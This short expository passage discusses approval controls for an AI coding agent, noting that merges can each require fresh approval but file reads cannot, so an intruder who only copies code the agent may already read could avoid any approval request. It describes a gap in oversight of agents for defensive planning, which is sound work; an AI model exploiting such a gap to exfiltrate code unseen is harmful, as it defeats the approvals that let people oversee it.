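A company using such a system could require fresh approval for every merge, because merges are few and a reviewer can see what each one changes. It could not do the same for reading files, since an agent may open hundreds in a single task. An intruder who only copied code the agent was already allowed to read might therefore never trigger an approval request.
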